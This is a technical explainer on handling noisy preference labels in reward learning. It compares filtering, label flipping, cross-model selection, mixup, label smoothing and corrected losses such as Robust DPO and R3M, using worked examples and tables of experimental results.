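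In the crouching example, the exchange would help if only one of the three models favoured crouching. Another model would then select labels that favour the upright gait, and the first model would train on them. But if all three had started by fitting the same five labels, all three would probably favour crouching, and exchanging selections would not help. TREND uses different starting weights and a different order of examples to make its models differ. This protects against errors caused by chance in training, but not against errors caused by a misleading set of labels.

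The models may also become more similar. Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, found that the predictions of two networks trained by co-teaching gradually converged, until each network was in effect selecting its own data again. To counter this, they train only on examples for which the two networks predict different answers, and each network gives the other its low-loss examples from that set. TREND does not include this step.

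### What selection and demonstrations each contribute

TREND also trains the policy directly on one to three expert demonstrations of the task, which makes its headline results harder to interpret. The demonstrations can produce good behaviour even when the reward model is poor. The agent learns to copy them before it sees any labels, in place of PEBBLE's exploration phase. It continues to copy them during the main training, where demonstrations make up half of each batch at first and a quarter after 50,000 steps.

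Huang and colleagues tested TREND on three tasks from Meta-world, a set of simulated tasks for a robotic arm, with five runs each. With 40% of labels wrong, it succeeded more than 80% of the time using one demonstration for Button Press, two for Drawer Open and three for Hammer. On Button Press they also tested the components separately. The success rates below are approximate:

| Button Press, 40% errors | No demonstration | One demonstration |
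|---|---|---|
| No selection (PEBBLE) | 0% | 50% at most |
| Selection by another model | 40% | 90% |

The 50% is inferred from TREND's reported lead of nearly 40 points over methods that had the same demonstration. On these figures, selection adds about 40 points with or without a demonstration, and a demonstration adds about 50 points to selection. So more than half of the 90% success rate may come from one demonstration of an expert pressing a button. But demonstrations weren't enough by themselves, since TREND also beat an agent that only copied them.

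Huang and colleagues also gave the same demonstrations to RIME. With 40% of labels wrong, TREND led the other methods given demonstrations by about 60 points on Drawer Open and 70 on Hammer. This is good evidence that its advantage doesn't come from demonstrations alone, but the comparison may have been unfair to RIME. Copying an expert replaces the exploration phase in which RIME prepares its reward model, so RIME may have lacked its warm start.

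On Hammer with 40% of labels wrong, about 80% of the labels TREND selected were correct. Of every 100 labels, it therefore kept 48 correct and 12 wrong ones, and discarded 12 correct and 28 wrong ones. A predictor that ranked about three quarters of pairs correctly could filter this well, so TREND does not need an especially accurate reward model.

Huang and colleagues also let each model train on its own low-loss comparisons, with everything else unchanged. On Hammer with a 40% error rate, this did worse than the exchange but better than PEBBLE, so self-selection helped somewhat despite its circularity.

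Zhang and colleagues found a similar order in reward models for language-model answers. Their method trains two reward models on comparisons ordered from easy to hard, and each model selects data for the other. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, after they randomly reversed some training labels.

| Training method | No labels reversed | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
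| Ordinary training | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| Easy-to-hard order, no selection | 73.7 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| One model selects its own data | 71.2 | 70.4 | 67.6 |
| Two models exchange data, no ordering | 75.1 | 74.1 | 72.3 |
| Exchange and ordering | 77.6 | 76.2 | 74.4 |

Self-selection beat ordinary training here as well. But if the self-selecting model also used the easy-to-hard order, as the design of the experiment suggests, it did worse with its filter than without one at every error rate. The exchange did not have this drawback. Its gain did not come simply from having a second model, because two reward models trained independently and then combined scored only 68.8.

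*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports less encouraging results for co-teaching. It tested the method on three collections of rated answers, after reducing the ratings to good or bad and reversing some of those labels. With co-teaching, the reward model explained 11.9% of the variation in the ratings instead of 8.7% on one collection, 41.6% instead of 39.5% on another, and 67.1% instead of 64.2% on the third. These labels concern single answers, so the result may not carry over to comparisons, but it suggests that an exchange between models does not always bring a large gain.

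### Labels from a vision-language model

Huang and colleagues also replaced the scripted teacher with Gemini-1.5-Flash, a small vision-language model from 2024, which compared images from the two segments. On the Drawer Open task, 36.4% of its labels were wrong. An agent trained on all the labels succeeded about 20% of the time, or 40% with one demonstration. TREND succeeded about 90% of the time.

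On Hammer and Button Press, up to half of the labels were wrong, and both TREND and the method it was meant to improve performed poorly. No way of selecting labels can help when random errors reach 50%. Real errors from such models may be even harder to handle, since Li and colleagues found that they tend to occur on pairs of similar-looking images. All three reward models could then learn the same mistakes.

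### Choosing how much to discard

TREND's selection rate of 60% equals the share of correct labels when the error rate is 40%. At an error rate of 20%, each model would skip at least 20 correct labels in every 100, even if the ranking by loss were perfect. On Hammer with 40% errors, Huang and colleagues tried rates of 50%, 55%, 60% and 65%. The method still worked with moderate changes but could do worse at the extremes, probably because low rates left too little data and high rates let in too many wrong labels. They recommend matching the rate to the estimated share of correct labels.

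Outside a simulation, nobody knows the share of wrong labels in advance. Han and colleagues assume that it is known or can be estimated from a set of checked labels. Yu and colleagues warn that such estimates are often inaccurate and advise keeping somewhat less data than they imply, for example 60% instead of 70% when the estimated error rate is 30%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating the share of wrong labels by having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5% of the comparisons. This works well for large collections. With 20,000 comparisons and 30% of labels wrong, the estimate would usually fall between 27% and 33%. With 1,000 comparisons, as in RIME's noisier Walker experiments, 5% is only 50 labels, and the estimate could easily range from 17% to 43%.

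Even when the true error rate is known, it may be the wrong share of labels to discard. With 40% of labels reversed, Zhang and colleagues' method scored 69.8 when it discarded 10% of each batch, 73.6 at 20%, 74.4 at 30% and 69.8 at 40%. This is likely because an imperfect ranking puts the most obvious errors first, so the last labels discarded include many correct ones. That is a reason to discard less than the error rate, the opposite of what Yu and colleagues advise. The best rate probably depends on how much data there is to spare and how well the losses separate good labels from bad.

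### Asking a reliable teacher

If a trustworthy teacher is available to check a sample of labels, the program can also send that teacher the comparisons whose labels are uncertain. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called ROVED. Most of its labels come from a vision-language embedding model, which scores how closely an image matches a written description such as "open the door". ROVED adds up these scores over each segment and labels the segment with the higher total as preferred. These labels take almost no effort to produce, but agents trained on the embedding model's scores alone failed at the tasks.

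ROVED sorts the cheap labels with RIME's thresholds:

- If the divergence is below the moving threshold, it keeps the label.
- If the divergence is above 6.9, which means that the predictor gives the label a probability below 0.1%, it flips the label.
- If the divergence is in between, it may ask the reliable teacher, for up to 32 comparisons in each round of 128.

ROVED uses its query budget on the middle group, all of which RIME would discard, and trains both the reward model and two small layers added to the embedding model on the answers. It also begins with 250 labels from the reliable teacher, so its predictor starts with some knowledge of the task, which a novelty bonus cannot provide.

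Ghosh and colleagues tested ROVED on eight Meta-world tasks, with five runs each, and found that it matched PEBBLE with 50% to 80% fewer reliable labels. Ghosh and colleagues' project page (2026) lists the numbers for four tasks:

| Task | Reliable labels, PEBBLE | Reliable labels, ROVED |
|---|---|---|
| Button Press | 4,000 | 1,500 |
| Door Close | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Window Close | 2,000 | 1,000 |
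| Drawer Open | 25,000 | 5,000 |

Asking the teacher about uncertain pairs explains only part of why ROVED needs fewer teacher labels. When Ghosh and colleagues sent the teacher random pairs instead, ROVED did worse but could still beat PEBBLE with the same number of teacher labels, so the embedding model's labels must have been useful in themselves. Training the embedding model on the teacher's answers also helped. Without this training, the success rate rose at first but later fell as the model's labels drifted further from the task.

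These experiments did not include RIME or TREND, so they do not show how ROVED compares with either. They also depend on a teacher that is nearly always right. In one set of experiments the teacher was Gemini-1.5-Pro, and ROVED needed half as many labels from it as a method that used it for every label. Ghosh and colleagues describe such models as accurate, but the error rates that Huang and colleagues measured for Gemini-1.5-Flash are a reason to check that accuracy on each task.

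ROVED also relies partly on the reward model to check the labels it is trained on. A comparison goes to the teacher only if the reward model disagrees with the automatic label, so when both are wrong in the same way, ROVED keeps the label and trains on it. Random checks use the teacher's time less efficiently, but they can catch these shared mistakes.

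## Reversing a label instead of discarding it

Most programs have no reliable teacher to consult, so they lose every comparison they discard. But if a yes-or-no label is wrong, the opposite label must be right, so RIME flips the labels of some comparisons it would otherwise discard. This wouldn't work for photographs sorted into ten categories, where knowing that a label is wrong still leaves nine candidates.

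### Keep, discard or flip

RIME flips a label when its divergence exceeds

$$\tau_{\text{upper}} = 3\ln 10 \approx 6.91$$

This means the predictor gives the label a probability below one in a thousand. Unlike the discarding threshold, the reversal threshold stays fixed throughout training. The table shows how RIME would treat five comparisons of 50-step segments at the end of training on Walker, when the discarding threshold has settled at 0.972.

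| Score gap in favour of the label | Gap per step | Probability of the label | Divergence | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.04 | 88% | 0.13 | Keep |
| −0.2 | −0.004 | 45% | 0.80 | Keep |
| −2.0 | −0.04 | 12% | 2.13 | Discard |
| −5.0 | −0.10 | 0.7% | 5.01 | Discard |
| −8.0 | −0.16 | 0.03% | 8.00 | Flip |

Small differences per step can add up to the one-in-a-thousand threshold for flipping a label. Each step's score can lie between −1 and 1, and a gap of 0.14 per step, or 7% of that range, is enough. If the reward model slightly but consistently overrates one gait, it can assign a probability close to 1 to the wrong answer on every pair that includes that gait.

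Flips, like discards, are provisional, and RIME stops flipping a label if the predictor becomes less sure.

The flipping threshold applies even at the first update, when the discarding threshold is still infinite and the reward model has learned only the novelty bonus. If the teacher prefers a segment whose states are on average 0.42 standard deviations less novel than the other's, the label is already past the flipping threshold. By RIME's published formulas, the comparison would enter training twice, once with each label, and the flipped copy would weaken the correction the teacher's label should make. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), a method for language models, avoids this problem by correcting no labels during a warm-up period, because early predictions are unreliable.

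### When disagreement is reason enough

A simpler rule would flip every label that the predictor disagrees with. Suppose the predictor ranks a share a of pairs correctly, a share ε of labels are wrong, and the two kinds of mistake are independent. The predictor and the label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the probability that a disputed label is wrong is

$$w = \frac{a\varepsilon}{a\varepsilon + (1-a)(1-\varepsilon)}$$

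This is above one half when aε > (1 − a)(1 − ε), which simplifies to

$$a > 1 - \varepsilon$$

Flipping the labels that a predictor disagrees with corrects more labels than it spoils only if the predictor is right more often than the labels are. If the predictor is right 80% of the time, a disputed label has a 31% chance of being wrong when 10% of all labels are wrong, and a 63% chance when 30% are. The break-even point is a label error rate of 20%.

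The condition holds even if the mistakes are not independent. When the predictor and the label are both wrong, they agree, so these cases reduce both sides of the inequality equally. They do change the percentages, and no rule based on disagreement can find the wrong labels in them.

A predictor can be more accurate than the labels it learned from, because it combines many of them. But if 10% of the labels are wrong, it must rank more than 90% of pairs correctly to be more accurate than they are, and a program can't check this without the error rate.

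Flipping every disputed label also makes the whole training set agree with the predictor. With the 80% predictor, 80% of the labels end up correct, whatever the original error rate. That is an improvement if 30% were wrong before, but a loss if only 10% were. Either way, every pair that the predictor ranks wrongly now has a wrong label, so nothing in the data can correct the predictor's mistakes. Even so, *RLTHF* (2025) reports a net gain on language-model data after flipping every label that its reward model disagreed with, which was 20% of one collection and 25% of another.

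### The cost of a wrong flip

Flipping a correct label does more harm than discarding it, because flipping adds false evidence as well as losing true evidence. In the earlier example of the crouching walker, discarding the disputed labels left nine labels, all in favour of crouching, whereas flipping them would have left 25 such labels. RIME's strict threshold would prevent this, since the predictor was only 60% sure at first.

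A simple calculation shows when each treatment is best. Let a correct label be worth 1 and a wrong label cost c, and let w again be the probability that a disputed label is wrong. The expected values are

$$\text{keep: } (1-w) - cw \qquad \text{discard: } 0 \qquad \text{flip: } w - c(1-w)$$

Keeping is best when w is below 1/(1 + c), flipping is best when w is above c/(1 + c), and discarding is best in between. If c is 1, there is no range in which discarding is best. If c is 2, the range is 33% to 67%, and if c is 9, it is 10% to 90%. Discarding therefore makes sense only if a wrong label does more harm than a correct one does good.

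Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each label a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 uses the label as given, 0.5 ignores it, and 0 reverses it. They simulated comparisons with known errors and chose the method's settings by how well it predicted clean labels. The chosen settings mostly reduced the weights of suspicious labels without reversing them. Luo and colleagues explain that reversing even a few correct labels harms the fit more than reversing a wrong one helps it.

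Reversal worked better when the errors were blatant. Another simulation allowed full reversal and put errors only on pairs whose true scores differed by more than a set minimum. The method reversed 27% of the wrong labels when the minimum was 1.5 and 85% when it was 4.5, and 98% to 99% of its reversals were correct. But its estimate of the teacher's preferences was still only about as accurate as with settings that only reduced weights.

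### Whether the predictor's confidence can be trusted

RIME's strict threshold is meant to make wrong flips rare, but this depends on calibration. A predictor is well calibrated if, of all the pairs that it ranks with 99.9% confidence, it ranks 99.9% correctly. If it is right on a share q of the pairs at some level of confidence, and label errors are random, the odds that a contradicting label is wrong are

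$$\frac{w}{1-w} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

The table shows what this means for labels at RIME's flipping threshold, where the predictor is 99.9% confident.

| Share of these rankings that are correct | Flips that are right, 10% errors | Flips that are right, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% (well calibrated) | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| 99% | 92% | 98% |
| 90% | 50% | 79% |
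| 80% | 31% | 63% |

Using a confidence threshold to decide which labels to flip is very safe if the predictor is well calibrated. But if it is overconfident and right only 80% of the time, using the threshold is no safer than flipping every label the predictor disagrees with.

The predictor may well be overconfident. Random errors at a rate of 10% affect even the most obvious pairs. A predictor whose probabilities matched the frequencies of these labels would never give a label a probability below 10%, so no divergence would exceed 2.3. For a divergence to reach 6.9, the predictor must be more confident than its noisy labels justify, or the filter must have removed the labels that disagreed with it. That confidence may be justified if the removed labels were wrong, but the filter used the predictor's own predictions to select them.

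Score gaps also tend to grow during training. Luo and colleagues point out that this makes a fixed cut-off flag more and more labels, so they divide each gap by a measure of the typical spread before judging it. RIME applies its fixed threshold to the raw gaps, so labels become easier to flip as the scores spread out.

It is hard to check whether a confidence of 99.9% is well calibrated. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty on a simulated walking task and found that calibration depended on the method. An ensemble of five networks, the method most like RIME's set of three, had the lowest squared error in its probabilities when it also chose which pairs to ask about. Zhou and Biyik's own method had the smallest average difference between confidence and accuracy.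 They measured that difference by sorting predictions into ten bins, which are too wide to test a confidence of 99.9%. Telling 99.9% from 99% would take several hundred checked pairs at that level of confidence, and RIME's noisier Walker experiments had only 1,000 labels in total.

Even a perfect predictor would miss some wrong labels, as the earlier example of a close pair showed. For a teacher whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, Luo and colleagues prove that the lowest possible error rate in telling a reversed label from an unreversed one, when the true score gap is d and both are equally likely beforehand, is

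$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{|d|}}$$

This is 45% for a gap of 0.2, 12% for a gap of 2, and 0.1% for a gap of 6.9. They also prove that if every gap among n comparisons is slightly above ln n, a perfect predictor can almost certainly find all the reversed labels. For 1,000 comparisons, ln n is 6.9, the same as RIME's threshold, though Cheng and colleagues do not derive it this way. These results concern the true gaps, which RIME can only estimate. They also assume one label per pair and no other evidence about the teacher. A program that knows who gave each label can combine evidence from many pairs and reverse all of an unreliable annotator's labels.

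### Confidence as an aim in itself

A second reason for flipping, according to Cheng and colleagues, is that it makes the predictor more confident and so lowers the entropy of its predictions. Entropy measures uncertainty. For a choice between two options, it is 0.69 when the probability is 50%, 0.33 at 90% and 0.008 at 99.9%. The idea comes from training classifiers with few labels, where pushing a classifier towards confident answers on unlabelled examples can help if the categories are well separated.

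Flipping is risky because it increases confidence in a prediction whether or not the prediction is right. Training on a flipped label widens the score gap that led to the flip, which makes similar pairs more likely to cross the fixed threshold for flipping.

SURF's results suggest that a strict confidence cut-off isn't enough protection. On two tasks, Cheetah and Sweep Into, SURF adds its own labels when its confidence is above 99.9%, the same level at which RIME flips. Cheng and colleagues found that SURF's return on Cheetah averaged 341 over five error rates, compared with 605 for PEBBLE, and its success rate on Sweep Into was 16%, compared with 19%. But SURF trains on up to four of its own labels for every label from the teacher, which is probably far more labels than RIME flips.

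A flipped label also has little immediate effect, so flipping differs little from discarding at first. At the threshold, the prediction and the flipped label are only 0.001 apart, so the correction to the score gap is tiny. As written, RIME's loss gives flipped labels extra weight, because it averages the kept and flipped comparisons separately and adds the two averages. With 600 kept comparisons and 10 flipped ones, each flipped label would count 60 times as much as a kept one, but its correction would still only equal that from a kept label 0.06 from the prediction. Flipping matters more if the predictor's confidence falls during the same update, because the flipped label then pulls the prediction back towards its earlier value.

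### What flipping added in RIME's experiments

Cheng and colleagues tested combinations of RIME's three components, running each one five times. The table gives average returns for Walker and success percentages for Button Press, with standard deviations. The version without any of the components is PEBBLE.

| Warm start | Discarding | Flipping | Walker, 10% errors | Walker, 30% | Button Press, 10% | Button Press, 30% |
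|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 749 ± 123 | 431 ± 157 | 93.1 ± 10.6 | 22.0 ± 13.8 |
| Yes | No | No | 821 ± 93 | 483 ± 144 | 92.7 ± 11.8 | 25.8 ± 16.2 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 688 ± 148 | 457 ± 190 | 97.2 ± 4.6 | 64.7 ± 26.5 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 886 ± 70 | 492 ± 188 | 89.8 ± 11.5 | 35.1 ± 24.1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 842 ± 107 | 693 ± 167 | 96.9 ± 4.0 | 51.4 ± 30.0 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 909 ± 132 | 741 ± 139 | 99.9 ± 0.3 | 80.0 ± 27.7 |

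Adding flipping to the other two components raised all four averages. The largest gain was on Button Press with 30% errors, from 51.4% to 80.0%. Without discarding, flipping raised three of the four averages but lowered Button Press with 10% errors from 92.7% to 89.8%, an exception to the paper's statement that flipping "always brings some improvements".

That drop is well within the spread between runs, but so are most of the gains. The gain of 28.6 points on Button Press has a standard error of about 18 points, and none of the eight differences is more than twice its standard error. Still, flipping did better in seven of the eight comparisons, which would happen only about once in 28 times if it had no effect. Flipping probably helps somewhat in these tasks, but five runs are too few to say how much.

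Flipping also seems to depend on discarding when errors are common. On Walker with 30% errors, flipping added 48 points with discarding but only 9 without it. Without discarding, the wrong labels left in training probably keep the predictor from becoming confident enough to flip many labels.

The third row gives the results for discarding and flipping together without a warm start. On Walker with 10% errors, this did worse than PEBBLE (688 against 749), although this difference is also within the spread. On Button Press it did better than PEBBLE at both error rates. Cheng and colleagues argue that the warm start matters on Walker because there are few labels, so the predictor has little to learn from before its predictions determine which labels to discard or flip. Walker had 500 labels at the lower error rate, while Button Press had 10,000.

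They also varied the flipping threshold on Walker with 1,000 labels and 30% errors:

| Flipping threshold | Flips labels with a probability below |
|---|---|
| 2 ln 10 | 1% |
| 3 ln 10 (RIME) | 0.1% |
| 4 ln 10 | 0.01% |

The strictest threshold worked best on Walker, but the middle one was chosen for its balanced performance across the locomotion tasks. The test was not repeated on Button Press, where flipping had produced its largest gain.

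When Li and colleagues ran the full RIME algorithm on Walker with 10% errors, its return was 848, close to the original 909. With 30% errors, its return was 363 ± 177, about half the original 741 and lower than that of every version in the ablation, including plain PEBBLE. The 378-point difference between the two groups' results at 30% is much larger than the 48 points that flipping added in the ablation.

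Counting how many flips are right would be more informative than comparing returns, and it is possible with a scripted teacher because the corrupted labels are known. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing how many labels a method keeps, down-weights and reverses, and how many of the reversed labels were originally correct. Cheng and colleagues do not report these figures for RIME, so it isn't clear whether the gain on Button Press came from many correct flips or from a few lucky runs.

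## Mixup, label smoothing and other ways to limit a label's influence

Discarding and flipping labels both require the program to identify which labels are wrong, which it does badly when its reward model is poor. Other defences avoid this step by changing the training examples or the loss for every comparison.

We can compare these methods by a label's pull, which is the size of the correction it makes to the score gap. Under the ordinary loss, the pull is one minus the label's predicted probability. In the earlier example with a score gap of 2.0, the pull is 0.12 for the correct label and 0.88 for the wrong one.

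### Blending two comparisons

Hongyi Zhang and three co-authors introduced mixup for image classification in 2017, in *mixup: Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization*. The program draws two training examples at random and trains on a weighted average of the inputs, with the same weighted average of the labels as the target:

$$\tilde x = m\,x_1 + (1-m)\,x_2, \qquad \tilde y = m\,y_1 + (1-m)\,y_2$$

Mixup draws a new weight m for each blend from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is symmetric around one half. When α is 1, all weights between 0 and 1 are equally likely. When α is 0.2, more than half of the blends are at least 95% one example. When α is 8, about two thirds of the weights lie between 0.38 and 0.62, so most blends are close to even. Zhang and co-authors found that mixup reduced memorisation of corrupted labels.

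Heo, Lee and colleagues (2025) brought mixup to preference-based reinforcement learning with Mixing Corrupted Preferences (MCP), which adds training data by forming linear combinations of labelled comparisons. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* that MCP needs no additional training, whereas RIME has to train its filter.

The most direct way to mix two comparisons is to average their first segments step by step, average their second segments in the same way, and average the labels:

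$$\tilde A = m A_1 + (1-m) A_2, \qquad \tilde B = m B_1 + (1-m) B_2, \qquad \tilde y = m\,y_1 + (1-m)\,y_2$$

### What mixing does to a wrong label

Suppose the reward model puts the first segment ahead by 2.0 in both comparisons, and this ranking is right. One label agrees with it (y = 1) and the other is wrong (y = 0). Suppose also that the reward is linear, so that the score of an average is the average of the scores. With equal weights, the blended pair has a score gap of 2.0 and a label of 0.5, and its loss is

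$$-\left[\,0.5 \ln 0.881 + 0.5 \ln 0.119\,\right] = 1.127$$

Training on the two comparisons separately gives losses of 0.127 and 2.127, which also average 1.127. The total pull is also the same, but mixing divides it differently between the comparisons. In this table, a positive number means that training pushes a comparison's score gap in the wrong direction.

| | Correctly labelled comparison | Wrongly labelled comparison | Total |
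|---|---|---|---|
| Average of separate losses | −0.06 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Equal mixture | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

Mixing therefore moves more than half of the wrong label's effect onto the correctly labelled comparison instead of removing that effect. The correctly labelled comparison's score gap now shrinks when it should grow.

The result also depends on which segment comes first in each pair. Suppose both comparisons show the same two behaviours, but the program lists them as (A, B) in one and (B, A) in the other. An equal mixture then makes both blended segments half A and half B. Any reward function gives identical segments the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the blend. Mixing therefore removes the influence of correct labels as well as wrong ones in this case.

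Any benefit against errors must therefore come from neural networks being nonlinear. A network with over 100,000 parameters can memorise a wrong label by making an exception for one pair of segments. Mixup makes such exceptions harder to learn because it keeps mixing that pair with different comparisons in different proportions. A set of 1,000 comparisons has 499,500 possible pairings, each with a continuous range of proportions. To fit the wrong label, the network must also give consistent answers for mixtures of that comparison with many others, most of them correctly labelled.

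Mixed labels also limit the network's confidence. For a blend labeled 0.5, the loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the network predicts 50%. More generally, mixup trains the network to change its predictions gradually between examples. This could help in reinforcement learning, where the agent looks for isolated inputs that the reward model scores too highly.

This benefit depends on averaging the segments. If the program averaged the reward model's scores instead, the calculation for a linear reward would apply to every network, and mixing two comparisons with the same score gap would not change their average loss.

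Averaging two segments may produce behaviour that neither contains. For example, two walkers might stride equally well but out of step, so that one has its left leg forward when the other has it back. An even average brings the legs together, and the blended walker hardly strides at all. If both walkers won their comparisons, mixup would train the reward model to prefer this nearly motionless walker. In a task such as pressing a button, mixup could also encourage partial credit for a half-pressed button, even if the real reward comes only when the button is fully pressed. A low α probably reduces both these risks and the protection against memorising, because most blends then stay close to a real segment.

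### Whether false labels spread

Xie and colleagues object that wrong labels can propagate through the mixtures and eventually harm learning. The example above shows how this could happen. If wrong labels are random, the share of two-comparison blends that contain at least one is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^2$$

which is 19% at an error rate of 10%, 36% at 20% and 51% at 30%. At the highest of these rates, a reward model trained only on blends would see a wholly clean target less than half the time.

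But these figures exaggerate the harm, because a contaminated blend usually also contains a correct label. On average, wrong labels still account for a share ε of the label weight. Mixing spreads the errors more thinly over more examples, and whether this helps or hurts depends on how harmful it is for the network to memorise concentrated errors.

Xie and colleagues' experiments cannot settle this because they do not include mixup. In the paper, they compare their method with a baseline modelled on PEBBLE's reward learning. Their project page also lists PREF-BI and Disagreement Learning as baselines, but no method based on mixup. The objection is reasonable, but it has not been tested directly.

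### Label smoothing

Label smoothing also uses labels between 0 and 1, but it leaves the segments alone and changes every label by the same amount. With a smoothing of s, a label of 1 becomes 1 − s and a label of 0 becomes s. The loss for a label to which the predictor gives probability p is

$$L_s = -(1-s)\ln p - s\ln(1-p)$$

and the label's pull falls from 1 − p to 1 − p − s. At s = 0.1, the predictor gets the lowest loss on a label by giving it a probability of 90%, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2. If the gap grows beyond that, the label pulls it back. This stops the reward model from becoming extremely confident about any single comparison, including one it has memorised.

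Label smoothing is a weak defence against wrong labels because it subtracts the same amount from every label's pull. In the running example, it reduces the wrong label's pull from 0.88 to 0.78 and the correct label's from 0.12 to 0.02. The wrong label now pulls about 40 times as hard as the correct one, up from seven times.

Label smoothing also shifts the average prediction in the wrong direction. In the running example, random errors at a rate of 10% already lower the best prediction from 88% to 80%, and smoothing by 0.1 lowers it further to 74%. The ranking stays right, but the score gap shrinks further, so other errors in the reward model can more easily outweigh it.

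Cheng and colleagues found no benefit when they added label smoothing to PEBBLE with 30% of labels wrong. The return on Walker was 425 with smoothing and 431 without it. On Hammer the success rate was 4.2% with smoothing and 8.6% without. The Walker results are effectively equal, given the usual spread between runs. The Hammer result does not show that smoothing does harm, since both success rates are very low. (The 16% given earlier for PEBBLE on Hammer comes from another set of runs.)

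Smoothing may still be useful for reducing overfitting in the reward model. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning Via Aligned Experience Estimation* uses it for this purpose and reports that its full method needs fewer labels. Bai, Zhao and colleagues also use regularisation in *STAR* because a reward model overfits when labels are scarce. Overfitting is a problem even when every label is correct, so needing fewer labels is not evidence that a method resists wrong ones.

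### Correcting the loss for a known error rate

If label smoothing pushes the average prediction the wrong way, a natural idea is to push it the other way. Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, does this for language models. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's score is

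$$r(s,a) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the model gives answer a to prompt s, π_ref is the same probability for a fixed reference model, and β is a scaling constant. An answer scores highly if training has made it more likely. The Bradley–Terry formula and loss are the same as before.

Robust DPO needs an assumed error rate ε. It takes a weighted loss for the label as given, subtracts a weighted loss for the opposite label, and rescales the result:

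$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)(-\ln p) - \varepsilon\,(-\ln(1-p))}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The correction works because the corrected loss, averaged over random label flips, equals the ordinary loss on the true label. The observed label is the true one with probability 1 − ε and the opposite one with probability ε, and the terms for the opposite label cancel in the average. With unlimited data and the right ε, training on noisy labels would therefore have the same objective as training on clean ones.

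On a single comparison, the correction may be surprising. The pull of a label becomes

$$(1-p) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

so every label pulls harder, including the wrong ones. At an error rate of 10% the addition is 0.125, which raises the wrong label's pull in the running example from 0.88 to 1.01 and the correct label's from 0.12 to 0.24. The correction helps because correct labels are more common, so the extra pull mostly goes in the right direction. At an error rate of 30%, the addition is 0.75, and it grows without limit as the error rate approaches one half.

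The teacher in the example would choose A 88% of the time without errors. If the program correctly assumes that 10% of labels are wrong, the correction brings the best prediction from 80% back to 88%. If it assumes 20%, the formula gives 101%. A prediction can't exceed 100%, so the score gap keeps growing for as long as training continues.

The corrected loss can also lead a model to memorise wrong labels. It has no lower limit, because the subtracted term grows as the model assigns a label a higher probability. When each pair has only one label, a flexible model can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between the two responses in every comparison, even those with wrong labels. Averaging over random errors does not prevent this, since the model is trained on only one version of each label. Robust DPO therefore seems best suited to large collections of comparisons with a well-measured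 error rate, and to training that stops before the model memorises them.

Christiano and colleagues also correct for a fixed error rate, by assuming that people sometimes answer at random. They put the error into the prediction, replacing the label's predicted probability p with 0.05 + 0.9p before taking the logarithm. The probability then never falls below 5%, which limits the loss however strongly the scores contradict the label. When the scores favor the rejected option by 8, the label has almost no influence on them.

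### R3M's cap on a label's pull

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each label its own correction instead of assuming one error rate for all. Their method, R3M, adds an adjustable number δ to the score gap g in favour of the label. If a label contradicts the reward model, a large δ can explain the contradiction as the annotator's mistake, so the scores need not change as much. To stop the program from explaining away every label, R3M charges λ for each unit of δ:

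$$L = -\ln\sigma(g+\delta) + \lambda|\delta|, \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

This is an ℓ1 penalty, which tends to set most corrections to exactly zero. The program alternates between finding the best δ for the current scores and updating the reward model with δ fixed. The best δ has a simple formula, so this step adds almost no computing time:

$$\delta = \max\left\{\ln\left(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}-1\right)-g,\; 0\right\}$$

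Whenever δ is above zero, g + δ equals ln(1/λ − 1), whatever the value of g. The corrected probability of the label is then exactly 1 − λ, and its pull, which is one minus that probability, is exactly λ. When δ is zero, the label already has a probability of at least 1 − λ, so its ordinary pull is no more than λ. R3M therefore limits a label's pull to

$$\min(1-p,\;\lambda)$$

With λ = 0.3, for example, the cap applies to every label with a probability below 70%. In the running example, it lowers the wrong label's pull from 0.88 to 0.30 and leaves the correct label's at 0.12. The wrong label's pull is then 2.5 times the correct label's, down from about seven times.

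The table compares the pull of a label under each loss. A negative gap means that the reward model disagrees with the label.

| Score gap in favour of the label | Ordinary loss | Smoothing, s = 0.1 | Robust DPO, 10% errors assumed | Random answers assumed (Christiano) | R3M, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
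| −5 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| −8 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.12 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

Christiano's version comes close to discarding the labels the predictor contradicts most strongly, so, like filtering, it risks ignoring a correct label about new behaviour. R3M never ignores a label completely. When the walker from the earlier example first starts to run and the predictor gives the teacher's correct label a probability of 15%, R3M reduces the label's pull from 0.85 to 0.30, but a few more such labels can still reverse the reward model's prediction.

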